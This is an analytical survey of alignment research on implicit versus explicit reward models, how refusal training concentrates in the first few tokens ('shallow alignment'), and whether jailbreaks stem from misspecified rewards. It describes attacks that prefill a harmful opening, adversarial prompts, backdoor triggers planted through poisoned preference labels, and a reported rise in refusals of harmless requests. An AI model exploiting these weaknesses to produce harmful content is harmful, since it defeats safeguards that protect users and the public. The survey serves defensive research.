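Before they had this explanation, researchers had noticed that implicit rewards generalize less well than explicit ones. Lin and colleagues found the two about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but on other datasets the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. When they trained Gemma 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on held-out pairs (75.3% vs. 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% vs. 68.3%).

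They also ran two more controlled tests. In one, the training pairs were summaries of Reddit posts and the test pairs were summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a different model wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second result is more informative here because an unfamiliar kind of request can't explain it.

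The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

### How one training step changes each reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed a cause for this dependence on wording. The dependence is puzzling because the two kinds of reward can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. They differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score.

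An explicit reward model computes its score from a single vector, the network's final hidden representation of the whole response. "I can't help with that" and "I won't help with that" probably have similar vectors, because hidden representations tend to encode meaning. An implicit reward instead adds up how likely each token was, which the network computes from the vector just before that token. The network's last layer has a separate row of weights for every token, so "can't" and "won't" are scored with different weights.

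Razin and colleagues worked out what a single training step does to a response that isn't in the training data. They held the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. Suppose the step uses a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. The explicit reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

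where $h$ is the final vector for a prompt and response, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Suppose the trained refusal has the vector (1, 0), the harmful answer has (−1, 0), and a reworded refusal has (0.9, 0.3). The inner product is 2 for the trained refusal and 1.8 for the reworded one, so the rewording gets 90% of the increase.

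The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Each comparison contributes the inner product of the vectors just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$. Comparisons with the preferred response count positively, and comparisons with the rejected response count negatively. If $a$ is the token in the new response and $b$ the one in the training response, the coefficient is

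$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token distributions at the positions where $a$ and $b$ occur, respectively. The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text so far is "I" in both the preferred training response and a new response, and the model gives "can't" a probability of 0.5, "won't" 0.4, and one other token 0.1. The sum in the last term is then 0.42. If the training response continues with "can't", the coefficient for "can't" in the new response is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and the coefficient for "won't" is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. The training step that makes "I can't" more likely therefore makes "I won't" less likely, by a slightly larger amount.

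When training makes a phrase in a preferred response more likely, it can make other wordings less likely, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to 1. This effect is strongest between tokens that would each have been likely in the other's place, such as near-synonyms. In rejected responses, by contrast, making one phrase for agreeing to help less likely can make its synonyms more likely.

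A paraphrase doesn't always lose reward, because identical tokens have positive coefficients. The shared words in "help with that" partly offset the loss at "won't". Paraphrases that share few words with the training responses are most at risk of losing reward.

### Words that never appeared in training

The clearest case is a one-token reply that training never used as a response. Suppose the only possible replies to the fake ID request are "No", "Sure", "Sorry" and "Okay", and training uses one preference pair, with "No" preferred to "Sure". If the hidden representations are fixed, training changes only the rows for those two words. Suppose this change adds 1 to the score for "No" and subtracts 1 from the score for "Sure", where the scores are the values the model converts into probabilities.

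| Reply | Role in training | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Preferred | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| Sure | Rejected | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Sorry | None | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| Okay | None | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

Training lowered the probability of "Sorry" even though it means the same as the preferred reply. It lowered the probability of "Okay" by the same factor, so the reward gap between "Sorry" and "Okay" is zero. More training on the same pair would change all four probabilities but leave this gap at zero.

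Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, that every training response is one token long, and that both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly. It also assumes that training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate and that the reference model is the starting model. Under these conditions, both rewards end up ranking every training pair correctly. But on pairs of single-token responses that didn't appear in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 0.5 however long training lasts.

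That 0.5 comes from ties, which count as half correct. Under these assumptions, training gives the implicit reward no basis for ranking responses that use the new words, but it doesn't make it rank them wrongly either. The explicit reward can do better, though it can also fail if the starting model's representations don't separate refusals from compliance in a consistent direction. Training moves its readout vector towards the direction that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin, so the explicit reward eventually ranks any new pair correctly if that direction does.

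The theorem concerns new responses. For new prompts, Razin and colleagues point to a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well if the responses are the same as in training. A stock refusal that appeared throughout the training data might therefore keep its high reward on a new harmful request, while a refusal worded differently might not.

### Agreeing and disagreeing in other words

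Razin and colleagues first tested the idea on a simple task. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the preferred answer was always the one that agreed. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers by hand, such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and updated all the weights, including those that produce the hidden representations.

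The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, on the training prompts and on 40 new ones. When the answers were reworded, with phrases such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement, the explicit rewards still scored 1.0. The implicit rewards scored about 0.02, which means they ranked disagreement above agreement almost every time.

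The theorem suggests a score near 0.5, so something must have reversed the order, and the wording of the answers may be part of the cause. Two of the four rejected training answers open with "My", and so do both of the reworded answers that agree. If training cut the probability of opening with "My" from 10% to 0.1%, that word alone would lower their implicit reward by 4.6 (before multiplying by $\beta$). This would still support the account, since treating "My" as a mark of disagreement is the kind of reliance on tokens that Razin and colleagues describe, and the explicit rewards did not show the same error. But the score of 0.02 probably reflects this particular set of phrases more than how often ordinary paraphrases reverse a ranking.

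### Paraphrase, translation and change of subject

The larger experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better response. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the responses in 200 test pairs, with instructions to reuse as few of the original words as possible, and translated the responses into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. In a second version, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to maths problems.

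The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
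| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

On the paraphrased pairs, the explicit reward was more accurate in every comparison between rewards that started from the same model. But paraphrasing lowered each reward's accuracy by between 6 and 7 points, so the explicit reward's lead barely changed, from 10.6 points before to 10.8 after.

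Even so, paraphrasing arguably hurt the implicit reward more, because that reward's accuracy was closer to the 50% that guessing gives. Paraphrasing removed almost half of the implicit reward's lead over guessing and about a quarter of the explicit reward's. By the same measure, though, translation into French hurt the explicit reward more, removing over two fifths of its lead and about a fifth of the implicit reward's. The token-level account doesn't obviously fit this result, because a French response shares hardly any words with the English training data.

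Razin and colleagues also attribute the difference on the unaltered test pairs to wording, because a held-out response resembles the training responses in meaning but uses different words. That is plausible, and the amount of training data may matter too, since a larger dataset contains more ways of saying the same thing and fewer test responses would depend on unfamiliar words. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples and found differences of less than 3 points on held-out pairs, though the two experiments also used different models and settings.

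The maths results are stronger evidence for the account. After training on RewardMATH, both rewards scored about 97% on held-out pairs, but on another set of maths problems the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. An implicit reward trained on general chat instead of maths did better on that second set, scoring 73.7%. This would make sense if the maths-trained implicit reward had learned the phrasing of RewardMATH's solutions, though the two maths datasets may differ in more than phrasing.

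The implicit reward often did better than the explicit reward when the subject changed. After training on UltraFeedback, its average accuracy across the maths and code tests was 72.0%, compared with 62.1% for the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues don't explain this, and expect that factors other than wording also affect how the two rewards generalise. The advantage may not be general. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which also cover maths and code, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward scored higher after training on UltraFeedback (83.0% to 71.7%), but their implicit reward scored higher after training on a different chat dataset (73.6% to 62.0%).

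By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes explicit reward models as suffering from distribution shift, whereas the implicit reward stays "inherently aligned with the policy" throughout training. This is true in the sense that the implicit reward is always calculated from the current model's own probabilities. But it can still rank responses differently from the people who labelled them, and these accuracy tests measure how often the two rankings agree.

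### Other explanations for the difference

Razin and colleagues argue that a model can learn an implicit reward that recognises good answers without learning to produce them. They argue that this rules out the usual explanation before their work, which was that implicit rewards are harder to learn because the model also has to generate responses, and producing a good answer is often harder than recognising one.

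The proof relies on the implicit reward measuring a change in probability. Training can put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without multiplying the probability of any correct answer by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, that is a factor of about 20. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a model that produces one 20 times in a billion can still rank every pair correctly.

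They checked this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists generally believe that finding one is hard in large networks. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer a valid route to an invalid one on 1,000 networks of ten points each. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. When they asked the model behind the implicit reward to write routes, it produced no valid ones. The task is artificial but well suited to revealing the supposed handicap, which didn't appear.

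Two smaller differences between the rewards could also explain the dependence on wording. Unlike the explicit reward, the implicit reward depends on the vectors at every position in the response and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward on the average of all the response's vectors, and an implicit reward with no reference model. The pattern of results stayed much the same. Choosing a better reference model is therefore unlikely to remove the dependence on wording, although the choice does affect the sign of a reward gap.

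They also tried a third kind of reward, the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. It ranked all the reworded answers about agreement correctly and scored 66.7% on the paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs, close to the explicit reward. The probability of "Yes" comes from the same last layer as any other token's probability, but the model computes it after processing the whole response, and always for the same token. An aligned model might therefore classify a reworded refusal correctly when asked about it, even if its log-ratio for that refusal is low.

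### Refusals in unfamiliar words

None of these experiments used harmful prompts, so we can only infer how they apply to refusals. Suppose safety training mostly contained refusals with the words "I can't", and someone measures the reward gap on the fake ID request using a refusal that starts "Unfortunately, I won't" and a harmful answer that starts "First,". Neither first word was common in training. If both lost probability by the same factor, these losses cancel. Suppose also that, after "Unfortunately, I", training raised the probability of "can't" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered that of "won't" from 0.4 to 0.08. If nothing else changed, the reward gap is log(0.08/0.4), or −1.6.

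The reward now counts as misspecified for this pair, even though the model continues "Unfortunately, I" with one of the two refusals 98% of the time, up from 90% before training. If the refusal had said "can't", the gap would have been +0.6. The sign of the gap depended on which refusal the experimenter wrote down, and training taught the model nothing wrong about forgery. Comparing several wordings of each response would reveal this dependence on wording.

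Dependence on wording is more dangerous for harmful answers than for refusals. If the rejected responses in training nearly all began with "Sure", training may have done little to discourage harmful answers that begin differently, and the model might give one, for instance when an attacker's prompt steers it towards that wording. A low reward for an unusually worded refusal does little harm, because the model can still refuse in its usual words.

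The effect of wording on a measurement depends on where the responses came from. Xie and colleagues sampled their refusals from the aligned model itself, so the phrasing was the model's own. Unfamiliar wording is therefore a poor explanation for the negative gaps they found on about 20% of prompts without a trigger. It is a bigger concern for tests that use refusals written by people or other models.

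The training method also matters. Razin and colleagues trained the implicit reward directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, whereas developers trained many aligned models with reinforcement learning or in several stages. At the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, two refusals with the same reward have the same log-ratio, whatever their wording. Real training stops short of that optimum and samples only some of the possible wordings. Each update still makes particular tokens more likely and others less likely, so some dependence on wording probably remains, though these experiments can't show how much.

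Two papers from 2026 provide indirect evidence about this account. Zhou and Li rephrased prompts and measured whether reward models kept the same ranking of four responses. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family kept its ranking more consistently than the implicit reward of its DPO counterpart. Zhou and Li didn't reword the responses, so the result doesn't test whether a reworded response keeps its reward.

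The findings in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* suggest that generalising by meaning has a drawback, because an explicit reward model that carries preferences over to new wording and subjects should carry over bad ones too. This fits the paper's finding that harmful preferences spread more widely in its reward models than in its chat models, though that comparison didn't measure the chat models' implicit rewards.

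The most direct evidence on safety is in the appendix to Lin and colleagues' paper. For Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one on the Safety part of RewardBench after training on each of three datasets.

| Training data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.1% | 68.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 37.7% | 33.3% |

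These differences of 2 to 6 points are in the direction the token-level account implies, but the test didn't isolate wording from other changes. Training data mattered far more. Switching from Chatbot Arena, which contains general conversations rated by users, to HH-RLHF, which includes labels for harmlessness, raised the accuracy of both rewards by about 35 points.

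## How the reward gap is spread across a response

Changing one word of a refusal can change its implicit reward because the reward adds up a separate log-ratio for every token. The same sum can show where in a response training had its effect. For a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},$$

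where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The reward gap is this sum for the harmless response minus the same sum for the harmful one.

Suppose training raised the total log-probability of a refusal's first four tokens by 6, lowered that of a harmful answer's first four tokens by 6, and left the log-probabilities of all later tokens unchanged.

| Part of the response | Refusal | Harmful answer | Contribution to the gap |
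|---|---|---|---|
| First four tokens | +6 | −6 | +12 |
| All later tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gap of 12 means the odds of this refusal over this harmful answer grew about 160,000-fold. But after the first four tokens of the harmful answer, the aligned model continues it exactly as the reference model would.

A token's log-ratio can fall without limit, but it can rise only until the token's probability reaches 1. If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 0.9, training can raise its log-ratio to at most about 0.1. So if the reference model would finish a refusal once it has begun, only the opening tokens' log-ratios can rise much.

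### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how the effect of alignment training varies by position in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions. They then ran the aligned and base versions of each model over these answers and calculated the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

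The KL divergence at a position is an average of log-ratios over the tokens the aligned model might write next, so it can differ from the log-ratio of the harmful token that follows. Suppose that at the first position the base model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to the harmful answer's first word, 0.1 to "I" and 0.4 to one other word, and the aligned model assigns them 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. The KL divergence is 2.0, while the log-ratios are −3.9 for the harmful word and +2.3 for "I".

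If the KL divergence at a later position is zero, every token's log-ratio there is zero. A low but nonzero divergence doesn't rule out large log-ratios, because cutting a rare token from 1% to 0.01% gives it a log-ratio of −4.6 but adds only about 0.01 to the divergence. Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its pretrained base, so some of the early divergence may come from learning to answer like an assistant rather than to refuse.

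Their other evidence is that refusals usually begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's aligned version opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with 50 other harmful requests, where every refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I" and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

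Qi and colleagues then tested whether such an opening is enough to make an unaligned model look safe. With no opening supplied, the base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started its answers with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. "I apologize, but I cannot" gave the lowest rate for both models.

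The base models were presumably trained on a lot of text in which someone says "I cannot" and then doesn't do the thing. Alignment training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal opening likely, because the model would then continue the refusal as the base model does. This result shows that the shortcut exists, and the KL measurements suggest that the aligned models rely on it.

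An experiment on further fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that the opening tokens matter. Training an aligned model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, it gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the instructions, up from 1.5%. They repeated the training with a loss that has a separate parameter, $\beta_t$, for each token position. If $\ell_t$ is the increase in token $t$'s log-ratio since fine-tuning began, the loss multiplies that token's usual gradient by $2\sigma(-\beta_t \ell_t)$. When $\ell_t$ is 1, the token keeps 95% of its gradient if $\beta_t$ is 0.1 but 24% if $\beta_t$ is 2.

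They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. The rate of harmful answers was then 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good (50.1 instead of 51.7 on a standard measure of word overlap). Ordinary fine-tuning on this data had barely weakened Gemma's refusals, so there was little for the new loss to improve.

If a shallowly aligned model's response opens without a refusal, the model may go on to produce harmful content.

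### What complete training would do

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment largely to which responses appear in training. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening that the reward could penalise.

Gu and colleagues also cite the KL penalty as a cause, because it discourages changes that aren't needed to produce a refusal. This explains why the later tokens of a refusal stay as they were. It is less convincing for the later tokens of a harmful answer, because the penalty weights divergence by how often the model reaches each point. If the model rarely writes a harmful opening, changing what follows it would barely increase the penalty, though it would also barely increase the expected reward.

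These models leave out a token's effect on the prospects for reward, which determines its log-ratio at the optimum of the training objective. For a partial response, let $A$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the reference model might finish it. The formula for the optimal model implies that each token's log-ratio is $\log A$ just after the token minus $\log A$ just before it. A token therefore gains probability if it improves the prospects for reward and loses probability if it worsens them.

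Suppose the reference model opens its reply to the fake ID request with "Sorry" 30% of the time, and always refuses after that. It opens with "Sure" the other 70% of the time, then gives instructions in 99% of those cases and backs out in 1%. The reward is −2 for instructions and +1 for either refusing or backing out. The table shows how the optimal model's gap between refusing and giving instructions is split across the response.

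| $\beta$ | Gap from the opening word | Gap from later tokens | Chance of backing out after "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 25.4 | almost 100% |

With $\beta = 1$, nearly all of the gap comes from the opening even though the reward is correct and training is perfect, so a gap concentrated in the opening does not prove that either is faulty. But the optimal model is 17 times as likely as the reference model to back out. With $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always backs out, and most of the gap falls after the opening.

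An aligned model that continues a harmful answer just as its base model would is therefore far from this optimum, assuming that backing out earns as much reward as refusing. The learned reward may still have matched the intended one.

### Why gradients are small at later positions

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because DPO trains on complete harmful answers, including their later tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why DPO might still change the probabilities of those tokens very little. Their explanation is based on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue a response the way it began. Formally, they assume that the base model gives each token after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, in both the refusals and the harmful answers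 used for training.

The probability of a nearly certain token is hard to change in either direction. If a token has probability $p$, a small change in its score (the value that the model converts into a probability) changes its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount. This factor is 0.95 for an unlikely first word with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word with a probability of 0.99. DPO trains the model to lower the probability of every token in the harmful answer, but the later tokens' probabilities barely change because the base model puts them near 1 once the answer is under way.

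Lyu and colleagues develop this into a proof. They show that past $t_c$, a small change to the model's weights has little effect on the next-token probabilities, provided that the weights affect the scores at a limited rate. It follows that the first gradient comes mainly from early positions, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. (In their version of DPO, the base model is the reference model.)

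The main theorem extends this to many training steps. Each step leaves the later tokens almost as predictable as before, so their next gradient is also small. The trained model therefore differs from the base model mainly in the first few tokens. The proof does not require the labels or the objective to be wrong.

However, the theorem covers only a limited amount of training. The more steps training takes, the smaller each one has to be, which caps the total change to the weights. The theorem also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, although Qi and colleagues' point about rare harmful openings applies there.

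The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues checked it on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both kinds of response, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. But they describe the level it reached as around 0.5, not close to 1, and claim only a "soft" version of the assumption.

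At a probability of 0.5, the bound on how far the next-token probabilities respond to the scores holds for every probability distribution, so the proof establishes nothing there. The factor $1-p$ is still 0.5, about half its value for a very unlikely token, and a long answer has many more late tokens than early ones. An average of 0.5 probably mixes nearly certain tokens with uncertain ones, and the argument works for the nearly certain ones. Autoregressive consistency therefore seems to be part of the reason for shallow alignment, but these measurements don't show how large a part.

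### Training that deepens alignment

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests to teach it to recover after starting a harmful answer. Half the time the target was an ordinary refusal; otherwise it was a refusal that came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The recovery examples read oddly because the text breaks off in the middle of a harmful instruction and starts refusing, so neither human writers nor the model would be likely to produce them. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it to repeat its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

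After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. The success rate of attacks on the opening of the response fell from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%. For attacks that alter the prompt, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions. The model's answers to ordinary requests won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

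This kind of training can widen the reward gap without changing how either response begins, because small losses on many later tokens of a harmful answer add up.

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone isn't enough, because a response can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training in three ways, all using Qi and colleagues' safety data:

- on ordinary refusals
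- on refusals that follow a harmful opening, as in Qi and colleagues' remedy
- on returning to a refusal from points throughout the response

The last method trained on one of 32 points in each example, choosing the point where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text over refusing again. The table shows the range of attack success rates after training across four versions of each test.

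| Further training | Attacks on the opening | Attacks at any point in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Refusals from points throughout | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The results for attacks at any point in the response were similar on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. Those attacks succeeded about 10% of the time or less after training on points throughout the response, compared with 13% to 35% after Qi and colleagues' remedy. On Gemma, though, attacks on the opening succeeded more often after training throughout the response than after Qi and colleagues' remedy.

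The top row is the most informative about reward misspecification. Every target in that row's training was a correct refusal of a harmful request, so the labels and the objective were right, but the model still failed about four times in five when a response had already started to go wrong. The other rows are weaker evidence for autoregressive consistency specifically, since examples of recovery should help whether the later tokens were unprotected because their gradients were small or because no earlier example had covered them.

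### Models that assess a request before answering

Two papers from 2026 report training methods whose effect isn't concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. Both methods train the model to write out some reasoning about safety before it answers.

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the model assess what the user wants, write "comply" or "refuse", and only then reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. One version of the training rewarded the model for choosing "refuse" in conversations known to be harmful and "comply" in those known to be harmless. Across five tests with multi-turn conversations, Llama trained this way gave safe replies 90.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% with the new instructions but no training, and 59.9% with neither. It also refused more harmless requests, 20.4% on one benchmark, up from 10.0%.

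The KL divergence between the trained model and the model that had only the instructions was spread over the positions where the assessment normally comes, peaked near the decision, and then faded. The instructions-only model is a good reference because the two models differ only in the training, so the divergence shows where training changed the model.

The text they used for the measurement is less suitable because it contains no assessment or decision. They scored every model on the original model's replies and marked where the decision usually comes in the trained model's own responses. The curve therefore shows that the divergence occurs at those positions, but not that it occurs on the words of an actual assessment.

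Their direct tests of the decision are more convincing. When they replaced the model's decision with "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they replaced it with "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer than them. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. But protection weakened later in the reply in every model, and on Qwen3 training had added little protection there.

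*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their answer. Training began with 100 examples of reasoning that identifies a harmful request and explains why to refuse it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for assessing safety in their reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a benchmark score for the safety of the reasoning rose from 24.6 to 77.9.

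The KL divergence between the trained model and the original stayed high across token positions on safety prompts and low on general prompts, so training is unlikely to have simply changed the model's style everywhere. However, each position's average includes only responses long enough to reach it, so the averages at later positions describe only the longer responses. A high divergence also doesn't show whether harmful tokens became less likely or the model merely worded its safety reasoning differently.

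These findings are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' account. An opening such as "I cannot" makes the rest of a refusal predictable, but a specific assessment of what a user intends is harder to predict, so training has more to change at later positions. Neither paper tested this explanation or measured reward gaps.

Both papers also start from models that already had some instruction or reasoning training, whereas Qi and colleagues started from pretrained base models. The divergences in both papers therefore describe only what the new training added. If the original safety training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was shallow, Ma and colleagues' comparison wouldn't show it, because both models they compare include that training.

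### What the total can hide

Xie and colleagues' reward gap is a single total, so a gap of 12 from the first four tokens looks the same as a gap of 12 spread over a hundred tokens. The two cases differ when the responses being compared begin the same way. Suppose two replies to the fake ID request share a four-token harmful opening, but then one gives instructions and the other refuses. The shared tokens have the same log-ratios in both replies and cancel, so the gap depends only on the later tokens. For the model in the first table, which changed only in the opening tokens, that gap is 0.

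The gap between a stock refusal and a harmful answer can therefore be large and positive even if the model has learned no preference between stopping and continuing. If training had also slightly lowered the probability of the particular words used to back out, the gap between stopping and continuing would be negative, and the reward would count as misspecified. This could happen even though the developers may never have rewarded continuing. More likely, their data contained no pair comparing the two, or the gradients on it were too small to matter.

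The later tokens can also reverse the sign of the total, because many small gains across a long harmful answer can outweigh the +12 from the openings. The harmful answer then gets the higher reward, even though training made the model far less likely to begin it.

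## How to tell a wrong objective from a surface effect

Suppose that, for the fake ID request, forging instructions get a higher implicit reward than a refusal. There are four main explanations:

- Wrong objective: training rewarded the harmful answer, for example because labellers preferred it.
- Bad generalisation: training rewarded refusals on the prompts it covered, but the model didn't extend this to the prompt in question.
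- Shallow learning: training rewarded refusals and the model learned to open with one, but the rest of its behaviour changed little.
- Misleading measurement: the model learned the right ranking, and the gap is negative only because of wording, length or the choice of reference model.

A misleading measurement calls for no change to the model at all, whereas the other explanations call for different labels or different training.

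### The case for each explanation

Xie and colleagues argue that misspecified rewards are the primary cause of aligned models' vulnerability to adversarial prompts. They point out that reward models rank fewer than 80% of pairs correctly when the responses differ only subtly, so wrong rankings should be common. In their backdoor test, poisoned labels almost always led to negative gaps when the trigger was present. When they tried adversarial prompts on Vicuna-13b, nearly every prompt with a negative gap got past the model's refusals.

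Their definition of misspecification includes bad generalisation, so their claim could be true even if every label had favoured refusal. The gap is also linked to behaviour partly by definition, because half of it describes the aligned model's current behaviour. Showing that training rewarded harm requires evidence about the labels or the reward model, which exists for the backdoored models and, less clearly, for InstructGPT.

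Xie and colleagues' results for ordinary models arguably fit the rival explanations better. A gap of zero means the aligned model's odds of giving the refusal rather than the harmful answer are the same as the reference model's, as if safety training had never happened. In most of the models, gaps on adversarial prompts clustered around zero, even though Xie and colleagues generated those prompts to make the gap low. If training had rewarded harm on such prompts, nearly all the gaps should have been negative, as they were with the backdoor triggers. This argument is only suggestive, because Llama-2-7B wasn't the true starting point for some of the models, so their gaps may be off by an unknown amount.

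*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, is the classic account of bad generalisation. It describes "mismatched generalisation", which happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form. Some of the prompts Xie and colleagues' system found seem to work similarly, since they turn the request into a translation or gap-filling exercise.

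Wei and colleagues also describe "competing objectives", where a prompt brings the training goals of following instructions and being safe into conflict. Suppose a refusal earns 0, and instructions for forgery earn +1 for helpfulness and −3 for harm. If the user also insists on a format that only a full answer can satisfy, and following it earns another 2.5, the forgery instructions total +0.5 and beat the refusal. The total reward then favours the harmful answer, although each part of the reward is sensible and no labeller may ever have preferred such an answer. The error is in the relative weights, so looking for bad labels would be a mistake.

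The best evidence for shallow learning is that Llama-2-7B-Chat, after more training on correct refusals, still failed about four times in five once a response had started harmfully. Shallow learning also explains why adversarial prompts bring the gap close to zero. Most of the positive gap comes from the opening tokens, so a prompt that makes a harmful opening as likely as it was before training removes most of the gap. The later tokens contribute little, and small differences between them determine whether the remaining gap is positive or negative.

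Measurements are most plausibly misleading for plain requests that the model refuses. Xie and colleagues' backdoored models mostly refused harmful requests without a trigger, but about 20% of the gaps were still negative. If the reward had strongly favoured harm, the models' answers should have reflected it. The gap can be positive or negative when the comparison includes a response that neither model would realistically write.

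### What each explanation predicts

Five checks could help tell these explanations apart.

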